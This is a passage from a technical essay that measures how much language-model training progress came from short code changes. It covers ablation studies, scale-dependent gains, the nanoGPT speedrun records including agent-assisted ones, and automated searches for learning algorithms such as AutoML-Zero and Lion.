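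His objection is stronger against the conversion into lines of code. As with any change of reference machine, the interpreter can do a lot of work that isn't counted in the program's length. Proteins in a cell fold through physics alone, while AlphaFold needs millions of learned weights to predict their shapes. Someone building a learning machine wouldn't have to simulate proteins, but might need a lot of code for functions that the brain gets from chemistry with little DNA. Computers also do some things more easily than brains, such as multiplying large numbers, so a program that does the brain's job could be longer or shorter than the DNA.

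The genome also lacks culture, such as calculus or Portuguese, which a child takes years to learn from other people. Kurzweil accepted this, and said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until somebody gave it knowledge and trained it. Under a definition of AGI based on learning, that knowledge counts as data, as it did for Turing's child machine. But a program the size of the genome would at best start with the abilities of a newborn baby.

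A programmer could also know that 22 megabytes is enough for one design and still have no idea what to write. Zador notes that evolution acted on quadrillions of individuals, and the genome holds only what survived. Byrnes is more hopeful about finding his few kilobytes of code, because he thinks an engineer could get them from published neuroscience instead of repeating evolution's search.

The comparison therefore supports an upper bound on what a human learner inherits of 539 megabytes for the whole compressed genome, and probably a few tens of megabytes for the part that matters to the brain. A program of a few thousand lines would fit within that bound, as would one of a few million.

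## Measuring how much progress came from changes to the algorithm

The code that trains language models has changed since 2017, and researchers have tried to measure how much progress came from those changes. Their results bear on Carmack's bet that the ideas still missing from AI are as simple as the known ones.

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to bring a model's loss down to 3.0, and a new one needs 4 × 10¹⁹. The gain is then 2.5. A developer can use the new method to reach the same loss with less compute, or use the original 10²⁰ FLOP to get a better model.

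Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function *f*. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches it with

*C* / *f*(*C*).

They count everything except compute as part of the method, including the model's design, the optimizer and the choice of how much data to use. If *f*(*C*) is the same for every *C*, an improvement helps a laptop and a data centre equally. If it changes with *C*, the improvement is scale-dependent, and might give almost no gain on a laptop but a hundredfold gain in a data centre.

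### The changes since 2017

Most of the well-known changes to the transformer are easy to describe. The original design rescaled its list of numbers *x* after each main step. Newer models rescale before the step:

old: *x* ← rescale(*x* + attention(*x*))

new: *x* ← *x* + attention(rescale(*x*)).

The new order leaves the direct route for gradients undisturbed. The rescaling is also simpler, because it no longer subtracts the average first.

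In the small network, microgpt replaces negative numbers with zero. Many newer models instead use SwiGLU, which calculates two lists of numbers and uses one to control how much of the other passes through. They also encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, as nanochat does. A mixture-of-experts model has several small networks in each layer and a scoring step that sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have more weights without doing more arithmetic per token.

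Two other changes did not alter the transformer's definition. In 2022 researchers corrected the rule for how much data to use when training a model of a given size. Later, researchers applied reinforcement learning to answers that a program can check.

| Change | Rough number of lines | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling before each step | 2, moved | 1.87 |
| Simpler rescaling | 4 | 1.09 |
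| SwiGLU | 5 | 1.17 |
| Rotary positions | 10 | 1.44 |
| New learning-rate schedule | 2 | Under 1.05 |
| Mixture of experts | 20 | Up to 2 |
| Data-to-model ratio | 1 | 3.7 at 2023 compute |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 50 | About 10, on tasks |

The line counts are rough estimates and cover only the core code. They add up to about a hundred lines, fewer than microgpt has without its comments.

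The first five gains come from ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to see what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried several learning rates for each version, since a new component can look bad because the old settings don't suit it. They took the figure for mixture of experts from other studies and cited Ho and Berg for the tenfold gain from reasoning models. However, a model that reasons at length needs more compute to run.

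### A total too large for its parts

These gains look far too small to explain past progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of that progress. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total reduction at about 22,000-fold. In image recognition, an earlier study found that the compute needed to match the network that won ImageNet in 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019.

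Ho's team used published results rather than controlled experiments. Developers with more compute may also have used better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold. Even a 2,200-fold gain would need explaining, because the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

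The changes saved less compute together than their separate gains would predict. The first five gains in the table multiply to about 3.55, but making all five changes to a transformer reduced the compute it needed by a factor of only 1.33. When the researchers included the switch from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

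Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. Reverting one part of a modern transformer may cause a similar mismatch. The figures also depend on the method of comparison. The researchers compared curves fitted to models of many sizes, but comparing individual training runs would have given 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

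Other studies suggest gains of about 2x from mixture of experts, 3x from better data and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The researchers found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the results with

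loss = 1.9 + *A* *C*<sup>−α</sup>.

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The rest of the loss falls as compute rises, at a rate set by α, which was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

That small difference in α has a large effect. Ten times the compute reduces the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match the transformer's reduction, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute (10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>). The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 at the easiest loss target to 29 at a harder one.

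Neither undoing the smaller changes to the transformer nor replacing Adam with plain gradient descent affected α much, although Adam reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The paper doesn't establish why the LSTM improves more slowly. One plausible reason is that it has to compress all the earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, while attention can access any of them directly.

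Correcting the data rule also matters more at large scale, for a different reason. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, their rule gives about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, recommends about 20 tokens per weight, which gives about 10 billion weights and 210 billion tokens for the same compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by only 7% at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and 3.7 at the 2023 level.

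Extending all these curves to 2023 produces a total gain of 3,360 since 2012:

| Source | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers that follow the 2020 data rule | 352 | 72% |
| Correction of the data-to-model ratio | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or assumed | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply. If two changes each give a tenfold gain, the total gain is a hundredfold, and each change gets half the credit. By this measure, replacing LSTMs and correcting the ratio account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The last row includes the gain from mixture of experts, so the many small edits to the transformer contributed very little.

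The reconstruction is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Better data, better tokens and a long list of untested changes could account for the gap, but so could an error in the curves. Fogelson, a co-author, has stressed that the team doesn't claim data must make up the difference.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Training a transformer with 29 million weights on 40 tokens per weight takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so the figure of 352 depends on straight lines continuing far past the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they let the whole curve move.

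The LSTM's curve could be wrong in a similar way to the 2020 data rule. Later researchers traced that rule's error partly to the small models used to derive it, and nobody noticed the error until developers were training much larger models. The authors found very little published advice on training large LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers. Better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

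The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported than the estimate of the total gain. It held in every test of the curves, and the advantage grows within the measured range. It also fits other estimates of the gain from switching away from LSTMs. The paper's figure at 2017 compute levels is 77, close to the earlier estimate of 60 by Ho's team.

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured rate of progress per year depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and never change the code. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because that gain stays at a factor of 2. The 63% comes from using one idea from 2017, the transformer, at larger scales, not from new ideas each year.

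### Where nanochat's saving came from

Byrnes's February 2026 analysis, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, relied on an earlier version of this work. He concludes that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, have probably produced less than a tenfold saving, or about 30% a year. He treats methods that make long context practical separately because he considers them important but couldn't quantify them.

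He tested his view on nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2. As an illustration, he suggested splitting it into four factors:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data) = 600.

The starting cost was about $43,000. Cheaper hardware, at 30% more calculation per dollar each year for seven years, reduces it to roughly $7,200. A better learning algorithm lowers it to $1,430, and optimization (code that uses the chips more fully) lowers it to $570. Better data brings the final cost to about $72. On a log scale, the learning algorithm accounts for a quarter of the total reduction and data for a third.

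Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his view was consistent with the total. He didn't measure them, and he says he has no experience of training language models. They can be roughly checked against the amount of calculation in each run. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, so at six operations per weight per token, training on about 100 billion tokens took around 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nanochat's January run took 4.33 × 10¹⁹, about 21 times less. Improvements to the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations, so their combined gain should be near 21, but Byrnes has 40. The cost per operation fell about 28-fold, while he has 15 for hardware and optimization together.

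The check depends on a guess about GPT-2's tokens, but it suggests that his factor for data, or for the algorithm, is too high. That would fit Karpathy's experience with FineWeb-Edu, which implied a two- to fourfold gain from data quality. If data contributed a factor of 4, the learning algorithm would still have contributed about 5. Either way, the saving from core code is a small fraction of 600.

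### Why other estimates are so much higher

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They put many benchmarks on one scale so they can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has access to evidence that outsiders lack, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records.

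Byrnes's rate of 30% a year compounds to less than tenfold over eight years, while sixfold a year would compound to 1.7 million-fold, so the two rates can't be measurements of the same thing.

Part of the difference comes from how performance is measured. Gundlach and colleagues use loss, which reinforcement learning after pretraining doesn't improve. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test conditions varied, so small differences in score may mean little. Still, a measure based on loss would show almost no progress across the three Sonnets and would rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

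Loss can also improve faster than abilities do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looked at the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measures of capability didn't speed up to match. The trend also includes the effect of any growth in compute, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

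Another part of the difference is how data is treated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts filtering the training data as software progress, because it includes anything that lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Byrnes keeps data separate. Both choices are reasonable, but only his is much use for judging the length of the core code, because paying specialists for better examples can improve a model without lengthening that code.

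Estimates of algorithmic progress can also accidentally include gains from growth in compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But if it trained the new design with only the 2025 budget, the old methods might match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference comes from using the new methods at a larger scale. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. The distortion is much larger in a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012.

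Byrnes suspects a similar double count in a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers then raise the figure back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who multiplies that by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice.

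| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, since 2018 | About 1.3 | Core learning algorithm, after the transformer |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Loss, with compute growing |
| Ho's 2024 study, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | Pretraining performance, with compute growing |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 | Benchmark scores |

*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) reports one forecaster's guesses that overall progress was about 4.5-fold a year on useful tasks but somewhat under threefold on loss alone. The gap between these guesses is smaller than the gap between Byrnes's and Ho's figures, but it is in the same direction and has much the same cause.

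The highest estimate measures how quickly models using less compute catch up with earlier ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A LessWrong reader objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency without any new idea. Models can also catch up through distillation.

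The higher estimates neither contradict nor confirm Byrnes's figure for core code. Kaplan could be right that algorithms matter more than compute if most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, data and careful engineering. A laboratory might also have private improvements to its core algorithm that would make Byrnes's tenfold figure too low. Nobody outside the laboratory can rule that out, although the known changes give no reason to expect private ones to need much code.

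### Short to write, expensive to find

Correcting the data rule meant changing one number, and it contributed more progress than all the small edits to the transformer combined. The correction took about two years to arrive. Byrnes gives two likely reasons: the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and exposing it required training a series of big models with different amounts of data. A researcher with a single graphics card could have made the change in seconds but would have had almost no way of knowing that it was right.

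Other good ideas may be hidden in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method could do worse than the old one in small models but better in large ones, so anyone who tested ideas only in small models would reject it. Their final experiments took three days on eight older chips. That was enough to measure the effect of moving two lines of rescaling code, but they had to extrapolate to estimate how much the transformer helped at full size.

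Access to compute therefore limits how fast researchers can find short improvements, even when AI writes the code for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

Under these assumed exponents, ten times as much human or AI labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would be ten times as fast only if the number of chips also increased tenfold.

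## The nanoGPT speedrun: a public record of code changes

Outsiders rarely see what a single edit to a training program achieves, because AI companies keep their code private and usually change several things at once. The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest founded by the programmer Keller Jordan, is an exception. According to the rules on Ecosyste.ms, contestants race to train a model with 124 million active weights on eight H100 chips until its loss on unseen FineWeb text falls to 3.28. That loss is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Karpathy's llm.c set the starting time of 45 minutes in May 2024.

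Every record comes with its code and training log, and most records change only a few things from the previous one. The target, data and hardware stay the same, so most of the difference in training time comes from the code changes.

### Where a 31-fold gain came from

From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time by a factor of 31, to 1.43 minutes. One researcher, helped by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, sorted all 77 records by how original the idea was. Shallow changes, such as a new setting or a newer library, and moderate changes, which adapt a known technique with some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Because the gains multiply, the deeper ideas contributed only another factor of about 1.5.

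The same researcher sorted the records by origin. Ideas imported directly from papers and libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6. Both classifications involve judgement, and a record with several changes got a single label. The results also depend on the order in which the changes were made. The first 20 records mostly brought an old program up to date with published research, and only one used an invented idea. A third of the later records used one, but by then the easy gains had already been made.

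The factor of 6.7 therefore comes largely from research that other people had already done. Contestants needed little time to copy those ideas into the program, but that time doesn't include the work of finding them.

### The edits themselves

The table gives rough estimates of the sizes of seven edits. Most of the figures for savings since 2025 come from Brunborg's list of record times.

| Change | Size of the edit | Training time saved |
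|---|---|---|
| Muon optimizer | A few dozen lines | 21% |
| FlexAttention | A library call and a short rule | About 30% |
| Lower cap on the model's scores | One number, from 30 to 15 | 4.8% |
| PyTorch 2.9 | None in the training program | 2.4% |
| Backout | One line | About 1.4% |
| Higher minimum learning rate, shorter passages early on | A few settings and a schedule | 1.3% |
| Smear | About four lines | 0.7% |

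The third record introduced Muon, the contest's best-known invention. Unlike Adam, which adjusts each weight separately, Muon works on a whole grid of weights at once. The gradient for a grid is a combination of directions, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths nearly equal, so the weaker directions also affect the update.

In symbols, Muon keeps a running average *G* of the gradient. This average equals *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold the directions and *S* holds the strengths. Muon aims for an update that leaves out *S*:

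*W* ← *W* − *η* *UV*ᵀ.

This is called an orthogonalized update. Finding *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon scales *G* until no strength exceeds 1, calls the result *X*, and repeats

*X* ← 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*.

Each repetition doesn't change the directions, but turns a strength *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. A strength of 0.5 ends at 0.77 after the same five repetitions, so the fivefold difference almost disappears. The strengths don't settle at exactly 1, but according to a comment in the code, copied in *Dataset Viewer*, values between about 0.5 and 1.5 don't hurt the model. The function takes about a dozen lines, and three of them do the repeated arithmetic.

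Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and, as *Aster* (2026) notes, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

In the twelfth record, contestants adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that lets a programmer write a short rule for which tokens may attend to which, such as "only earlier tokens in the same document". PyTorch then generates a fast kernel that skips most of the excluded comparisons. Creating FlexAttention took PyTorch's developers far more work than switching to it took the contestants.

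Upgrading PyTorch requires even less understanding. The seventh record came from upgrading to version 2.5, and version 2.10 later cut training time by about 1%. But one upgrade in 2025 made the then-current record a second slower, so somebody still had to time each new version.

Backout and smear are changes to the model itself. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, which gives later layers context and also determines the final prediction. Backout subtracts some of the earlier layers' contributions just before the prediction. The model learned to subtract about half, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Smear adds a little of the previous token's numbers to each token's own, so attention doesn't have to fetch them. The model learned to add 7% on average.

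The contestant who came up with the smear code and most of the other gains in that account doesn't work in AI and had been studying language models for six months in their free time. Someone with little training can evidently find useful edits when each test takes a few minutes and gives a clear result.

While working on the record in the table's sixth row, an AI system called Station found a bug that people had missed for months. The program's compiled code was ignoring `window_size`, the setting for how far back a token can attend. The program still ran without an error and produced a good model, so nothing in the results pointed to the mistake. A line count would include the setting as working code.

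### Less calculation rather than faster calculation

A record can fall because the chips run faster or because the program needs fewer operations. Estimates of the FLOP used by successive record holders suggest that nearly all of the 31-fold gain up to early 2026 came from needing fewer operations, with everything else contributing a factor of only about 1.1. These estimates come partly from AI systems reading the logs, and 1.1 looks a little low, because about twenty entries in Brunborg's list up to March 2026 are clearly engineering, such as faster kernels, and their combined speedup is about 1.25-fold. Both figures could be right if other changes made the chips run less efficiently. Either way, most of the gain came from changes to what the program calculates, which count as core code.

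Engineering may matter more in general than it did in this contest. When the contest began, llm.c was already fast because it used FlashAttention and compiled code, so its successors had less waste to remove than a program from 2019 would have had. A contest with a small model also can't measure the value of the engineering needed to fit large models on the chips.

The reduction in FLOP comes to about 1.6-fold a year when spread over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. A 31-fold gain over just the 22 months of the contest would be about 6.5-fold a year. The lower rate is the better guide to research progress, because many of the ideas that contestants imported date from between 2019 and 2024 and only had to be combined. It is close to the rate of 1.58 that experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply for models of this size, although their figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch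 to transformers.

It is higher than Byrnes's 30% a year for core code, and the total is well above his limit of tenfold since 2018. Tuning to one model size could explain some of the difference. Contestants can choose a learning rate or a layer to delete because it suits a 124-million-weight model, but the same choice may do nothing for a larger one. Jordan has said that some of the changes are unlikely to scale. Some changes don't depend on the model. For example, training sped up when the model had 56 or 72 of one kind of adjustable number instead of 64, apparently because of how the chips read memory.

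Still, not all of the gains are limited to tiny models. They look similar at 1.5 billion weights, though slightly smaller. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun's code. Replacing LSTMs with transformers became more valuable with scale. None of the speedrun's changes clearly does, but a contest held at one small size is poorly suited to finding such a change.

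The record also doesn't measure the effect of better data, since everyone uses the same dataset, and it leaves out failed ideas. A one-line edit might be the only one of twenty attempts, or two hundred, that worked. The account of the 2025 records recommends having 20 bad ideas to get a good one.

### From 86 seconds to seven

By October 2026 the record had fallen from 86 seconds to 39.9, and Brunborg then reported 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original. Two records account for most of this gain. The first cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds with many changes, including a table of 84.6 million rows that gives the model extra numbers for particular short sequences of tokens. The rules limit only the weights active for each token, so a huge table is allowed if the model reads just a few rows at a time.

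Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens followed each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. At each position, the program gives the model the most common next tokens as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them. For example, after "If you prick us, do we not", a table containing this line from *The Merchant of Venice* can supply "bleed" even if the model has never trained on the play. On several such passages, a model without hints had a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while the record's loss was between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the total gain came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

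The idea is much older than transformers. Google's 2006 translation system predicted words from counts of short sequences. Combining those counts with a neural network cut the record by 83%, slightly more than the 81% from all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. A long series of 1% gains is therefore not evidence that only small gains remain.

But the new system stores part of its knowledge in a table instead of the weights, and the table draws on far more text than the model trains on. The contest therefore no longer measures only how fast a small network learns. The gain would probably be much smaller for a model trained on trillions of tokens, because it would already have learned many of the common phrases.

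### Records by AI agents

In 2025 AI agents had trouble even reproducing known records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents given one record's code could match the next record's speed. Agents using reasoning models such as R1 and o3-mini fell short of the human solutions, even with detailed descriptions of the code changes.

By April 2026, the official history credited each of four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. Hiverge improved the connections that skip layers and the communication between chips. Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, Aster made kernels read memory more efficiently, and Station contributed the record that exposed the ignored setting. According to the times in Brunborg's list, the four records together cut the training time by under 4%.

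None of the four introduced a deep idea, but neither did most human records from the same period, and four cases are too few for a comparison. It is also unclear how much people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used, and how many attempts failed. The size of a gain can be uncertain too. *Aster* reports a saving of 1.6 seconds, from 96.8 to 95.2, but the saving in Brunborg's list is 0.4 seconds, from 92.1 to 91.7. Other people's changes had probably entered the list first and made part of Aster's change redundant.

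In June, an automated system at the company Recursive beat a record of 79.7 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives its time as 77.5 seconds, and Wang (2026) gives 77.34. According to BestHub, this closed 18% of the gap to the hardware limit, which would put the limit at about 67 seconds. Within five months the record was a tenth of that. This was possible because such a limit applies only to a particular way of doing the calculation, which Brunborg changed.

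The speedrun's optimizer track gives a clearer view of what agents can do alone. It counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 chip-hours. The better one, Claude Opus 4.7, reduced the count to 2,930 steps, below the human record of 2,990. Both agents could read other contestants' submissions and relied on them heavily. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

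A larger test later that year removed internet access and started 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after 811 experiments over almost nine days, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Fable closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record of 2,600 without seeing the human solutions. Its training data may still have included similar methods, and Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs.

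Almost all the models proposed the same successful ideas, but they differed more in how they tested them. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run or a test spoiled by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. One of Fable's late retests saved 31 steps. Fable also tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone.

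Kimi K3 ran a small simulation to find better values for the three numbers in Muon's formula. The new values bring the strengths closer to 1, which should have made the update more accurate, but training the model with them gave worse results. In the main speedrun, a different method of making Muon more accurate had cut the time by 0.3%.

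## Searching for short learning algorithms automatically

The agents in the speedrun started from a program that people had already made fast. Other researchers have tried to automate the earlier step of discovering the learning algorithm. If that worked well, a computer could look for the ideas that Carmack thinks are missing.

Suppose researchers want to replace Adam in microgpt. They first choose a language for candidate optimizers, such as arithmetic on the gradient and a few stored numbers. They also choose training tasks, perhaps lists of names from several countries, and a score, such as the loss after 1,000 rounds. A search method then proposes candidates, trains a model with each one and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Finally, the researchers test the best candidate on tasks not used in the search, such as generating city names or training a larger model. This is program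 search if the candidates are programs. Meta-learning is a broader term for using one learning process to produce or improve another.

Every score requires a training run. At a minute per run, Karpathy's laptop could test 1,440 optimizers a day.

### The limit on blind search

The simplest method is to generate *N* random programs and keep the best. Anyone with the same random-number generator and seed could recreate the winner from its position in the list, which takes log₂ *N* bits to write down. Picking the winner therefore adds at most log₂ *N* bits to what people had already built into the language and the generator. A million trials add at most about 20 bits, and a trillion about 40, the equivalent of five characters of text. Each further bit requires twice as many trials, as in Levin search.

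A search can find much longer programs if it selects in steps. A program of 20 instructions, with 1,000 possibilities for each, is one of 10⁶⁰, so finding it takes about 200 bits. But if each correct instruction improves the score, the search can try 1,000 options for the first instruction, keep the best and move on to the second. It then needs only 20 rounds of 1,000 trials, or 20,000 in total, and each round supplies about 10 bits. This works only if unfinished programs score better than an empty one, and a program that calculates gradients but never uses them to change the weights does not.

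Gradients supply more information per trial. If the candidate is a neural network with a million weights, one calculation can estimate how the score would change with each weight. This works only when small changes to the candidate have small effects, so gradients can be used to adjust weights but not to choose between a sine and a square root.

A language model can make better guesses than random search. Suppose one random edit in 100 million improves a program, while one in 100 of a language model's suggestions does. The model then needs one-millionth as many guesses for each improvement, a saving of about 20 bits. It learned most of those bits from papers and code that people wrote.

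### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to supply as little human knowledge as possible. Each candidate algorithm had one function to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, most of them at high-school level. The researchers left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

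The search used evolution. The computer keeps a population of programs, picks a few at random, copies the best of them and makes a random change to the copy. The copy replaces the oldest program. A change might add or remove an instruction, alter one of its inputs or rewrite a whole function.

The researchers also measured how rare good programs are. They generated random programs to fit data that followed a simple linear formula, and made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function. Only one program in 10⁷ did better than standard gradient descent, or about 23 bits. For some slightly harder versions, the rate was as low as one in 10¹², or 40 bits. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on the easier problem, and its advantage grew with difficulty.

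Next, they used data generated by small neural networks with random weights. When evolution had only one such network to imitate, it copied the network's weights into the program. With 100 networks, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learns by gradient descent. The tidied program has 14 instructions. Its update for the second layer isn't quite correct, because it uses only whether a neuron is active, not how active it is, but the program works. Here, too, the researchers had allowed only operations that such a network uses.

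The fairest test started with empty programs and a much longer list of operations. The task was to tell apart two kinds of object in small, simplified photographs. The search's 10,000 processes could have tried around 10¹³ programs in five days at the speeds the paper reports. The resulting programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 experiments. After tuning, the best program correctly classified 84.1% of full-size test images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method.

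The winning algorithm multiplied pairs of inputs, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and combined the weights from all its training steps. People had already published versions of these ideas. The search language also had no practical way to express convolution, which is very important for images.

### Loss functions and curiosity

Other searches kept most of a known algorithm and replaced one part. In reinforcement learning, DeepMind's DQN learns *Q*, a prediction of the total future reward after an action. It trains each prediction towards the reward *r* that the agent just received plus the highest prediction for the next situation. The error is

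*δ* = *Q* − (*r* + *γ* max *Q*<sub>next</sub>),

where *γ* is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. DQN's basic loss is *δ*².

Co-Reyes and Miao, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a 2021 project that evolved the loss function, as a step towards a single algorithm for a wide range of problems. From scratch, evolution rediscovered the method of training towards *δ* = 0. Starting from DQN, it found

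loss = *δ*² + 0.1*Q*.

The extra term discourages high predictions, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate. The researchers evolved this loss on simple control problems and grid worlds, but it also worked on Atari games. The term adds only a few characters to DQN's code.

In 2020 Ferran Alet and colleagues searched for curiosity algorithms, which give an agent extra reward for exploring. They considered about 52,000 short programs and found two new ones that matched or beat published human designs. Specifying one program out of 52,000 takes fewer than 16 bits. So few bits were enough because the programs' building blocks included whole neural networks and a method for finding similar past experiences.

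### Lion

The best-known optimizer from program search is Lion. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) by evolving programs from AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Candidate programs could use 45 mathematical functions and store two numbers per weight. Evolution did much better than testing two million random programs (about 21 bits of selection), none of which came close to AdamW.

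For each weight *θ* with gradient *g*, Lion stores one running average, *m*. With its default settings, a training step is

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λθ*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*.

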